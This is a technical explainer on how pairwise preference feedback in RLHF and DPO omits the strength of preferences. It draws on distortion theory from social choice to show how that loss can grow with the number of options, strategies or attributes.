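# Does comparative feedback say less about the true objective as AI models gain more behavioural options?

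## Comparisons, reward models and what counts as an option

Comparative feedback consists of judgments that one of an AI model's outputs is better than another, with no score attached. Developers use it mostly to train language models, and mostly for qualities that nobody can check mechanically, such as tone or whether a refusal is sensible. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns many such judgments into a numerical score and then trains the model to produce outputs that score well. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi point out in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) that comparisons are cheap to collect in bulk and can reward subtle improvements.

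Comparisons also leave out how much better one output is than another. A label that ranks output A above output B doesn't show whether B is nearly as good or useless. Zhao and colleagues argue that this omission can do more harm as a model gains more ways of answering. If so, comparisons would become a worse guide to the true objective just as models became more capable. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as an option.

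### From one label to a trained policy

Suppose a prompt asks for a weekend itinerary for a family with a toddler, and the model writes two responses, A and B. An option's utility is a number for how good it really is for a person or task. Here, A has a utility of 0.8 for the family and B has a utility of 0.6, but nobody observes these numbers. A labeler reads both itineraries and marks A as better.

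To get from labels to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option rises with its utility lead along an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the two utilities, and a higher β means that comparisons follow utility more reliably. With β = 5, A has a 50% chance of winning if the utilities are equal, 73% if its utility is 0.2 higher, and 88% if it is 0.4 higher. Fitting infers the score gap from the labelers' choices. If 73 of 100 labelers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. That gap is β times the utility lead, so a lead of 0.2 at β = 5 fits exactly as well as a lead of 0.1 at β = 10. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding a constant to both scores changes no prediction.

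*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this curve. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would instead give the Thurstone model, whose curve is slightly different.

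In practice, developers don't ask a hundred people to compare the same pair. Sun and colleagues note that N responses often come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with just one other. Developers therefore use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. Because it works from the text itself, it can also score responses that no labeler has seen. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which established the standard method, used about 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset of some 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same utility gap and labelers erred independently, that rate would mean that each labeler picked the better response about 84% of the time.

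The last stage changes the policy, the rule, usually probabilistic, by which a model picks its output. Training raises the expected score r and charges a price, λ, for moving away from the starting policy:

maximise E[r] − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far a trained policy has moved from its starting policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, so it is zero when nothing has changed. In his online textbook, the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular choice as of 2026 and cautions that KL divergence is not a true distance.

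The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ). Suppose the original model is equally likely to write A or B, and A scores 1 higher. With λ = 0.5, the trained model writes A 88% of the time, and with λ = 0.1, more than 99.99% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant that skips the separate reward model. The best policy is a known function of the reward, so one can calculate the reward difference between two responses from the policy's probabilities. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains how DPO uses this relation to fit the policy to the labels directly. DPO does not recover any missing information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that it is equivalent to RLHF in their setup and shares its losses.

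A reward model can also be useful without any further training of the policy. Best-of-N draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which is the learned score being optimised. Only the order of the scores affects which output is kept. Sun and colleagues build on this point, arguing that a reward model can stretch or squeeze the true scale and still pick out the good response, as long as it keeps the order. In training with a KL penalty, the size of the score gaps matters too, because doubling every gap has the same effect as halving λ.

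### Where developers still use comparisons

In early 2023, RLHF was much of what people meant by post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable product. The RLHF Book now treats it as one of several parts, alongside instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as matching a mathematical answer to a known solution or running test cases on code. These rewards have driven the largest gains in reasoning and tool use, according to Zhao and colleagues, while comparisons have worked well in instruction tuning and safety training.

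Recent model reports show this division of labour, with variations. For the language model Step 3.5 Flash, developers used rule-based checkers for logic and code and model-based verifiers for science questions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also describes a reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, which compares each response with a fixed reference and converts its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 preference pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. The writing pairs came from responses that an in-house reward model had already scored, so the method turned scores back into rankings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training data.

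DeepSeek went further for tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing the conventional reward model with one that judges outputs using rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision where no verifiable reward exists. Rubrics produce a score instead of a ranking, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge. AI models increasingly judge comparisons, though the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many systems keep some human supervision because an AI judge's biases can distort the objective.

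The question of what comparisons leave out therefore matters most for open-ended work such as creative writing, research reports and trip planning.

### Order without distance

Ordinal information gives the order of options. Cardinal information also says how far apart they are in value. Consider two readers and three responses:

Reader 1: A = 1.0, B = 0.9, C = 0
Reader 2: A = 1.0, B = 0.1, C = 0

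Both readers rank A first, B second and C last, so without noise they answer every comparison identically, even though the first finds B a fine substitute for A and the second finds it nearly worthless.

The difference doesn't matter as long as the model can give both readers A, but it does when a choice involves a trade-off. Suppose a single response has to serve three users. Two of them value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the third values A at 0 and B at 1. With noiseless labels, A wins two of the three comparisons, but its average utility is 0.4, compared with 0.67 for B. A model that could tell the users apart would give each their favourite, for an average of 0.73, and would need only each user's ranking to do so.

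### What "more options" can mean

An option, or alternative, is one thing that can be chosen. Theorems in this area usually write m for the number of options, but papers differ in what they treat as an option.

"Options" may mean the candidate responses to one prompt. Their number rises when a developer samples 1,000 outputs instead of 10, even though the model is unchanged. Gölz and colleagues consider m alternatives of this kind for a single prompt, to which users assign different utilities.

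Zhao and colleagues count strategies instead. They picture a trained model as a set of "circuits", each a way of turning a query into a response, plus a mechanism that routes queries to circuits. In this picture, post-training improves the routing but adds no circuits. One circuit might solve a mathematics problem by working meticulously and backtracking often, while another might write a clean solution directly. The set of strategies a model can carry out is its repertoire. A larger repertoire is the closest match to the everyday idea of a model that can do more kinds of things, and sampling more responses does not enlarge the repertoire.

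Options can also be understood as reachable outcomes. A model that can run code or book a hotel can bring about results that a text-only model cannot. The number of outcomes need not rise and fall with the number of strategies, since several strategies may end in the same booked hotel, and one strategy combined with a new tool may lead to many new results. A labeler who compares two finished trips learns little about the reasoning that produced them.

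These differences limit how widely any single result applies. For example, a theorem about m strategies applies to m sampled responses only if the responses relate to the model's choice in the same way the strategies do.

### Four causes that could widen the gap

The cause most specific to comparisons is that they don't record how strong a preference is. Zhao and colleagues isolate it by assuming that the developer has unlimited computing power and can collect unlimited noiseless comparisons on demand. Any remaining loss must then come from the format of the data, so collecting more comparisons will not help.

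That loss also depends on one choice serving many contexts. A context is a user or a prompt whose utilities can differ from those of others. For Gölz and colleagues, the contexts are people. RLHF fits one reward model to a whole population, so it optimises for a "mythical" user who may resemble nobody. For Zhao and colleagues, the contexts are queries, which vastly outnumber the internal distinctions a model can draw between them. The model may therefore be unable to tell apart two variants of a problem that call for different strategies. Better recognition of contexts would shrink this part of the gap even if the labels stayed purely ordinal.

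A shortage of comparisons is a more ordinary statistical problem. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons, according to Sun and colleagues. They contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of rival models. The site had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, whereas a response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one. The reward model therefore has to generalise from similar text, and additional options make the problem worse only where that generalisation fails.

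Stronger optimisation can widen the gap between the reward model and the true objective even when the labels and the set of possible outputs stay fixed. A larger N in best-of-N, or a smaller λ, favours outputs that the reward model rates very highly, and some of those ratings are wrong. Researchers call it overoptimisation when training raises the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward (the score that stands for the true objective in an experiment) starts to fall.

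A more capable model may well bring several of these changes at once: a bigger repertoire, more varied users, sparser label coverage and harder training. A drop in quality after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence that missing information about preference strength caused it.

### Bits per label and the share of the objective

"Less information" is also ambiguous. One reading is that each label carries less information. A yes-or-no comparison carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and less if the label is noisy. If the labeler picks the better response 73% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the label carries about 0.16 bits about which response is better. The one-bit maximum doesn't depend on how many responses the model could have written.

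The amount there is to learn grows with the number of options. There are m! (m factorial) possible orders of m options, so ranking them takes log2(m!) bits.

| Options ranked (m) | Distinct pairs | Bits in a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 8,529 |

The row for nine options helps to explain a problem that OpenAI's researchers reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 comparisons, but these hold at most 18.5 bits between them, because many follow from the others. When the researchers shuffled all such comparisons into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. The bottom row shows how little information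 sparse labelling provides. A thousand responses compared once each, in 500 pairs, yield at most 500 bits, while ranking them all takes 8,529.

The other reading of "less information" is that the labels determine a smaller share of the objective. Even a complete ranking leaves part of it undetermined. If the best of m options has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the other m − 2 utilities can take any values that respect the order, so each added option brings one more number that comparisons without noise cannot determine. The number of unknown utilities does not measure harm, because an unknown utility matters only if it could change which option the policy should choose. Distortion, a concept from social choice theory (the study of voting rules), measures the harm directly. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves.

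## How much is lost when only rankings are known

Suppose a user wants a weekend itinerary, and a labeler who knows that user's tastes correctly ranks every response the model could write. The top response is the best one, no matter how far behind the second is. For a single context, a complete, correct ranking is therefore as good as the true objective for choosing a response, however many options the model has.

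Choices with uncertain results are an exception. The two readers described earlier have identical rankings but value B at 0.9 and 0.1. A gamble with equal chances of A (worth 1) and C (worth 0) is worth 0.5 to both, so the first reader should take B and the second should gamble. *Optimal social choice functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2015) points out that expected utility theory defines strength of preference by how people choose among such gambles.

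Where results are certain, the loss appears once a single option has to serve several contexts with different stakes.

### One choice for several contexts

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two options. Half of the users prefer a to b, and the rest prefer b to a. Suppose the developer picks a. The users who prefer a may value both options at about 0.5, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. Option a then has an average utility of about 0.25 and b about 0.75, three times as much. Picking b would be no safer, since the intensities could be the other way round. Tossing a coin gives an expected utility of about 0.5 in either case, which cuts the worst ratio from 3 to 1.5.

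Distortion generalises this ratio. Voting theorists call the contexts voters, and they call any method that turns rankings into a choice a voting rule. For a given rule,

distortion = worst case of (average utility of the best option ÷ expected average utility of the rule's choice)

The worst case covers every possible set of rankings and, for each set, all utilities consistent with it. A rule with a distortion of 5 always secures at least a fifth of the achievable utility, and some situation brings it down to about that level. The rankings themselves contain no errors. (Inconsistent answers can carry information about strength, which changes the limits.)

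*The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) introduced the measure with software agents in mind. These agents usually assign an exact utility to every candidate, but an election uses only their rankings. Boutilier and colleagues applied the idea to people, who find it much easier to rank options than to score them.

A small case from Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, shows what a rule can do about the missing information. Three voters rank three options:

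Voter 1: X, Y, Z
Voter 2: Y, X, Z
Voter 3: X, Z, Y

The best response to these rankings is a lottery that picks X with a probability of about 0.59 and Y otherwise, which gives a distortion of about 1.54. Always picking X, the majority's favourite, would raise the distortion to 2.5. That worst case occurs when voters 1 and 3 are indifferent among all three options and voter 2 wants only Y, so that Y has an average utility of 5/9 and X has 2/9.

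These figures depend on the unit-sum assumption that each voter's utilities add up to 1, which gives every voter equal weight. Without it, one voter's utilities could be a million times larger than anyone else's without changing any ranking. Boutilier and colleagues prove that even a randomised rule would then have a distortion of at least order m, growing at least in proportion to the number of options. Ebadian and colleagues note that choosing an option at random already achieves order m, so without a common scale the rankings would be nearly useless in the worst case.

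### Why the loss can grow with the square root of m

Equal weights help, but they don't stop the growth. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every randomised rule has a distortion of at least order √m. With m = 100 options, their construction runs as follows:

1. Divide the voters into √m = 10 equal groups, and let each group rank a different option first. The rest of each ranking can be anything.
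2. Any rule has to divide its probability among the options. Ten options have a group behind them, so at least one of these ten gets a probability of 0.1 or less.
3. Suppose that the group behind this neglected option cares intensely. Its members value their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0. All other voters are indifferent and value each of the 100 options at 0.01. Both patterns fit the rankings, since a voter who is indifferent may list the options in any order.
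4. The neglected option has an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. Every other option has 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
5. The rule's expected average utility is at most 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.019. The ratio is 0.109 / 0.019, or about 5.7.

Any option a rule neglects could be the one that the group with intense preferences favours. With 10,000 options and 100 groups, the same steps give a ratio of about 51.

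| | m = 100 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 100 |
| Average utility of the neglected option | 0.109 | 0.010099 |
| Average utility of any other option | 0.009 | 0.000099 |
| Highest expected utility a rule can guarantee here | 0.019 | 0.000199 |
| Ratio | 5.7 | 51 |

In general the ratio is (m + √m − 1) / (2√m − 1), which is close to √m/2 when m is large.

The number of groups matters as much as the number of options. With 100 options and two groups, choosing at random between the two groups' favourites is right half the time, and the ratio is about 2. With 100 groups, the intense group is so small that satisfying it adds little to the average, and the ratio is again about 2. The loss is greatest between these extremes, where the intense group is large enough to affect the average but still hard to identify.

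If the number of contexts stays small, new options can't increase the loss without limit. Suppose there are g equal groups, each with a single ranking, and a rule picks a random group's favourite. Each group gets its own favourite with probability 1/g, so the rule secures at least 1/g of the best achievable average. With ten groups, the rule's distortion is therefore at most 10, however many options the model has. This argument doesn't need the unit-sum assumption.

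The construction also depends on everyone having to share one option. A model that could tell the ten groups apart would reach an average utility of 0.109 from the rankings alone, the same as the best shared option.

Ebadian and colleagues show that the growth does not depend on the unit-sum assumption, which pushes an indifferent voter's utility for each option down to 1/m as options multiply. They use approval utilities, under which an option is worth either 1 or 0 to a voter and the total can vary. Applied to 100 voters and 110 options, their argument gives each voter a different favourite. The remaining ten options are second choices, each shared by a different group of ten voters. The voters in one group approve of both their favourite and their shared second choice, while everyone else approves only of their favourite. That shared option satisfies ten people, and any other option satisfies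 at most one. The rankings are the same whichever group it is, and any rule must give at least one shared option a probability of 0.1 or less. If that is the option ten people approve of, the rule satisfies at most 1.9 people on average, and the best option satisfies about 5.3 times as many. This argument requires the number of distinct voters to grow almost as fast as the number of options.

### How close rules come to the limit

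Boutilier and colleagues also designed rules that nearly match their lower bound. The simplest, the harmonic rule, gives an option 1/k points for each voter who ranks it kth. Half the time it draws an option with probability proportional to its points, and otherwise it draws one uniformly at random. The points an option gets from a voter are an upper bound on its utility to that voter. Each voter's utilities sum to 1, so if the option in kth place were worth more than 1/k, it and the k − 1 options above it would together be worth more than 1. The rule's distortion is at most of order √(m log m).

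Ebadian and colleagues removed the remaining logarithm. Their rule draws a committee of √m options so that, for any option, fewer than one voter in √m on average prefers it to every committee member. The rule then picks a random committee member half the time and a random option from the full set otherwise. For most voters, the committee contains an option at least as good as the true best one, and a random pick from the committee finds that option one time in √m. The rule's distortion is at most 2√m. They also note that the proof by Boutilier and colleagues supports a lower bound of √m/2, so the best possible distortion lies between 5 and 20 for 100 options and between 50 and 200 for 10,000.

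Such guarantees don't require complete rankings. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, report that knowing each voter's top √m options is enough to keep the loss to order √m. With only first choices, the loss remains of order m.

Deterministic rules, which always pick the same option for the same rankings, do far worse, with a best possible distortion of order m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch why plurality, the rule that picks the option with the most first places, achieves this. The winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m to its voter, so its average utility is at least 1/m². The best option's average utility is at most 1, so the distortion is at most of order m².

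No deterministic rule improves on that order. Suppose that m − 2 options are each ranked first by an equal share of voters, and each of the other two is ranked second by half of the voters. If the rule picks one of those two, the voters who rank it second may value only their first choice, so the chosen option may be worth nothing to anyone. If the rule picks any other option, the few voters who rank it first may value all options equally, while half of all voters value one of the second-ranked options at 0.5. That second-ranked option is then worth about m(m − 2)/4 times as much as the chosen one, or 2,450 times as much when there are 100 options. Training with a very small λ comes close to a deterministic rule, because the resulting policy puts nearly all its probability on one output.

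### Typical losses

Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* that the worst case can always be reached with extreme utilities, where each voter values some number of top options equally and gets nothing from the rest. For small numbers of options, they also calculate the exact distortion of randomised rules that award points by rank, and find it significantly lower than the general upper bounds.

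The Borda count picks the option that wins the largest share of its pairwise comparisons. Its worst-case distortion is unbounded, because an option that everyone ranks second can win even if it is worth nothing to anyone. But Boutilier and colleagues prove that no rule does better on average when utilities are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1.

In that setting, a position in a ranking is a good substitute for a score. The option in kth place of m has an expected utility of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), so the 30th of 100 options is worth about 0.70. This estimate becomes more precise with more options, as its standard deviation falls from 0.24 with two options to at most 0.05 with 100. A long ranking can therefore contain a good deal of cardinal information if one has the whole ranking and knows the distribution of utilities. Real utilities need not be uniform or independent, although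 Boutilier and colleagues also found very low average losses for the Borda count on a real dataset.

### When utilities are distances

Metric distortion replaces utilities with distances. Voters and options are points in a shared space, such as a map of political opinions. The rule uses only each voter's ranking of the options from nearest to farthest, not the distances themselves. The aim is to choose an option with a low average distance to the voters, so distortion becomes the average distance to the rule's choice divided by the lowest average distance to any option.

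Constant bounds now hold for any number of options because going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). Suppose b is the best option, the rule picks a, and at least half of the voters prefer a to b. Let D be the distance between a and b.

- Every voter who prefers a is at least D/2 from b. The route from a to b through that voter is at least D long, and b is at the end of its longer leg. The average cost of b is therefore at least D/4.
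- For a voter who prefers b, a costs at most D more than b. At most half of the voters are in this position, so the average cost of a exceeds that of b by at most D/2.
- The excess is no more than twice the cost of b, so a costs at most three times as much as b.

The calculation involves no other option. An option that a majority prefers to each rival would satisfy this bound, but such an option doesn't always exist. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, a series of papers lowered the best proven guarantee for deterministic rules from 5 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, the lowest possible for such rules.

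Randomised rules can do better, depending on what information they use. In its review of related work, *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists the following best results for several kinds of input.

| Information about the voters | Best possible distortion, randomised rules |
|---|---|
| The majority winner of each pair | 4 |
| The share of voters on each side of each pair | 3 |
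| Combined rankings of every three options | 7/3 |
| Every voter's full ranking | between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

The upper figure for full rankings fell quickly in 2026. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) lowered it from 2.753 to 2.5, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.1248. The lower figure depends slightly on the number of options, m. According to *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026), it is a limit that the known lower bounds approach as m grows. In this setting, more options make rankings slightly less adequate, and then the effect levels off.

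Even under the metric assumption, distortion can grow with the number of options, m, if the voting rule is poor. Gkatzelis and colleagues list plurality's metric distortion as of order m. Anshelevich and colleagues report that every deterministic rule that awards points by rank, including the Borda count, has a metric distortion of at least order √(log m). The Copeland rule, which picks the option that beats the most others by majority, has a constant bound for distances but no bound for unit-sum utilities. Gkatzelis and colleagues built rules that do nearly as well as possible under both assumptions, because one can rarely be sure whether the metric assumption holds. Even for the location of a public facility, people may care about what else is nearby, or their inconvenience may rise faster than the distance.

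A low cost ratio does not guarantee a high share of the achievable utility either. In the example with 100 options and ten groups, let cost be 1 minus utility. The best option then has an average cost of 0.891 and the rule's choice 0.981, which is only 10% higher. But the rule's choice has an average utility of 0.019, which is 5.7 times lower than the best option's 0.109. The cost ratio is close to 1 because most users get little from any option, so all the costs are high. Constant metric bounds are informative when the best option serves nearly everyone well. If the best option's average cost is above 1/3 on this scale, a guarantee of at most three times that cost allows a choice with zero utility.

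### When a few attributes determine value

A prompt has too many possible responses to list, so a bound that grows with the number of options, m, is largely uninformative about training on human feedback. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) make this objection in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* and describe options by their attributes. Each option has a score on each of d attributes, and each voter has a weight for each attribute. To get an option's utility for a voter, multiply each score by the voter's weight for that attribute and add the results. For example, if a reader weights accuracy, warmth and brevity at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a response scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its utility for that reader is 0.30 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.39.

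The weights and scores are never negative, and each set sums to 1. Ge and colleagues also assume that the options are varied enough for some mixture of them to reproduce any voter's weights. The unit-sum model is the special case in which every option has its own attribute, so d = m.

In this model, d plays much of the role of m. The limits depend on whether the rule can use the options' attribute scores or only the rankings.

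| Rules | Attribute scores known | Attribute scores unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | order √d | between order √d and order d |
| Deterministic | between order d² and order d³ | at least order d²; whether any bound in d alone exists is open |

None of the upper bounds in the table contains m or the number of voters, n. With 20 attributes and known scores, the best randomised rule has a distortion of at most 2√20, or about 9, whether there are a hundred options or a million. A deterministic rule achieves a bound without m by first shortening the list of options. For each attribute, it keeps an option with the highest score, which leaves at most d finalists. It then picks the finalist with the most first places.

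Plurality and the harmonic rule lack this protection. Plurality's distortion is of order d times the smaller of m and n, and the harmonic rule's distortion has no bound in terms of d alone. Suppose that all voters want the same option and every other option is worthless to them. The harmonic rule still gives points to the worthless options, and their total grows with the number of options. It picks the right option about 10% of the time with 100 options and about 5% with 10,000, so the ratio rises from 10 to 20. This growth comes entirely from the rule, since every voter ranks the right option first.

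The difference between m and d matters, for example, when some options are near-copies of others. Adding a rephrased version of a response raises m by one, which raises every bound in m. In the linear model, the copy has the same attributes as the original, so it changes neither d nor the set of utilities that could have produced the rankings.

Ge and colleagues also tested their rules on film ratings and on a survey of opinions about abortion. They calculated the worst-case distortion for the actual rankings with different numbers of attributes (d). The distortion fell as d rose, although the theoretical lower bounds rise with d. The tests used 25 films and five opinion statements, with 100 voters in each case, so they are weak evidence about very large sets of options. Also, d was a setting in the procedure that described the options, not a count of the things people care about.

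### New points or new dimensions of value

In the linear model, the effect of a larger repertoire depends on whether the new behaviours add new dimensions of value. Suppose a travel assistant learns fifty new writing styles. If users judge them all by accuracy, warmth and brevity, m rises but d stays at 3, so with known attribute scores the upper bound of 2√d stays at about 3.5. Now suppose the assistant learns to book hotels. Users may also care about how freely it spends their money and whom it gives their passport details to, and they will disagree about how much each of these matters. Those two extra dimensions would raise d to 5 and the upper bound to about 4.5.

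Some of these dimensions may have mattered to people all along. Most people have views about an assistant spending their money, but those views could not affect their choices when none of the available responses could spend any. A developer could not have learned about these views from comparisons of the old responses, however many they collected.

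## A trained model as a set of strategies

The contexts in the examples so far were mostly people with different tastes. Requests from a single person can cause the same loss if the model cannot tell which requests need different treatment. Zhao and colleagues analyze this case by treating queries as voters and a model's strategies as candidates. Even if labelers agree completely about every response, training on their comparisons can still produce a poor policy.

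The strategies are the "circuits" introduced earlier, so m is now the number of strategies. The model first turns a query into one of a limited number of internal representations, then uses that representation to pick a strategy, possibly at random. Post-training can change both steps, but the set of strategies stays fixed.

Suppose a travel assistant can either write an itinerary straight through or check each item and revise as it goes. Checking wastes effort on most trips, but it fixes the few itineraries that include a closed museum. If the model represents both kinds of request the same way, it has to use the same strategy for both. Post-training changes which requests share a representation and selects a strategy for each group, but the model's capacity limits how it can group them.

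### A strategy that never comes first

Zhao and colleagues start with a model that gives every query the same representation, so training can only choose one default strategy. Their example has three queries and three strategies. With specific numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
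| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

A strategy earns two Borda points for each query on which it is best and one for each on which it is second. According to an earlier result that Zhao and colleagues rely on, standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, so it would select A. Strategy C is never the best for any query, but it is always close, and its total utility is 35% higher than A's.

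More generally, suppose C falls short of A by a on each of the first two queries and is worth b on the third. C is then the best default whenever b is greater than 2a. Choosing A instead reduces the value obtained by at most a factor of 1.5, and the reduction approaches that factor as a nears 0 and b nears 1.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. If C were worth only 0.1 on every query, the rankings would be the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice.

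### Why the guarantee worsens with more strategies

Zhao and colleagues' main theorem applies to every pretrained model and every training method that uses only comparisons, even unlimited and noiseless ones. For each such pair, there is an objective for which the best achievable average utility is at least of order √m times what the method achieves. This holds when queries far outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw, even if the utilities of all strategies add up to 1 for each query. Zhao and colleagues also prove a related theorem for one kind of noisy comparison.

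The proof applies the √m construction from the previous section to each representation separately. It adds a step to show that the model can't avoid the loss by telling groups of users apart. With 100 strategies, the proof splits the queries at random into ten groups and makes a different strategy best for each group. The model has a limited number of ways to sort queries into representations, and a random split is very unlikely to line up with any of them. Some split therefore stays mixed however the model sorts the queries, with about a tenth of the queries behind each representation coming from each group. For each representation, the policy must then neglect at least one group's best strategy, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. If the groups are evenly mixed, the loss is again a factor of 5.7.

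The theorem proves that a bad objective exists, but it doesn't show that such objectives are common. Because the groups are random, two versions of the same mathematics problem may require unrelated strategies. Real tasks usually have more structure, which a model can learn from. The constructed objective is so hard to route that even a developer with exact scores could reach an average utility of only 0.109.

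The theorem also doesn't describe a single task as a model improves, because the worst-case objective is different for each m. On a fixed task, a new strategy can widen or close the gap. In the three-query example, a model with only A and B would correctly choose A. Adding C raises the best total to 2.7, but RLHF still chooses A, so the ratio rises from 1 to 1.35. If the model then gains two slightly worse versions of C, worth 0.89 and 0.88 on every query, the Borda scores become 8 for A and 9 for C, so RLHF switches to C and the loss disappears.

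The loss can also be large when a model has few options. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method restricted to comparisons can always find the best feasible model, even if only the developer's preferences count. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a second model is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model therefore wins two of the three comparisons. Each prompt has only two responses, and the loss comes entirely from unequal stakes. The √m theorem limits how unequal the stakes can be by requiring each query's utilities to add up to 1.

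Whitfill and Slocum also followed 100 validation prompts through a DPO run. The overall training loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began. So training trades some prompts against others, although a higher loss on a prompt doesn't show whether the trade was bad.

### Better routing can shrink the loss

A more capable model may have more strategies and also be better at choosing among them. The full version of the theorem allows for this. With n queries, the distortion is at least of the order of the smaller of two terms:

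√m and n / (√(n × (log|Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|)

Here |Z| is the number of representations, and |Φ| is the number of ways the model could learn to assign queries to them. Both grow with the model's capacity to draw distinctions, which makes the second term smaller.

With a million queries, and ignoring constant factors, the second term is about 10 if |Z| is 1,000 and log|Φ| is 9,000, so strategies beyond the first hundred do not increase the guaranteed loss. If |Z| rises to 50,000 and log|Φ| to 200,000, the second term is only 1.8, and the bound is nearly vacuous however many strategies there are.

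Which term matters for a real model depends on how one counts queries and representations. Zhao and colleagues treat even small variations of a problem as separate queries. A model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has a log|Φ| of at most about 10¹¹, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word prompts. These figures suggest that the √m term matters more, but users will never send most of those prompts, and the theorem weights them all equally. |Z| is even harder to determine. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers that may differ for every prompt. If every state counted as a representation, |Z| could exceed n and the bound would be trivial. The theorem is informative only if |Z| counts the distinctions that the model can use to choose a strategy.

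The three-query example shows more clearly what routing does. Suppose the three queries are equally common, and the model predicts with some accuracy whether a query is the third one. It can then use one strategy for queries that look like the third and another for the rest. The table compares choosing both strategies by Borda count with choosing them from the exact utilities.

| Accuracy of the guess | Average utility with comparisons | Average utility with exact utilities | Ratio |
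|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

At 80%, comparisons lead the model to use A or B according to its guess, even though it would still do better using C for everything. At 95%, a compromise would hardly help.

Models can learn very well which strategy to use when the kinds of problem are easy to recognise. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. On harder problems, models that had learned only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had learned only backward reasoning at about 50%. A model that had learned both began by picking between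 them at random. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to at least 95% on both kinds of problem, mainly by teaching it which strategy suited each kind. The larger repertoire clearly helped here, but the reward came from checking answers rather than from comparisons, and the wording of each problem made its type plain.

Recognising how much thought a question needs is harder. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tests whether models avoid long deliberation on simple questions and still reason enough on difficult ones. No model did well on both. The best open-weight model scored 68.3%, within three points of the best closed one, and all open-weight models outside its family scored below 50%. Those models are more than a year old, so the scores are better evidence that this kind of routing is difficult than of how well current models do it.

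### How many strategies a model has

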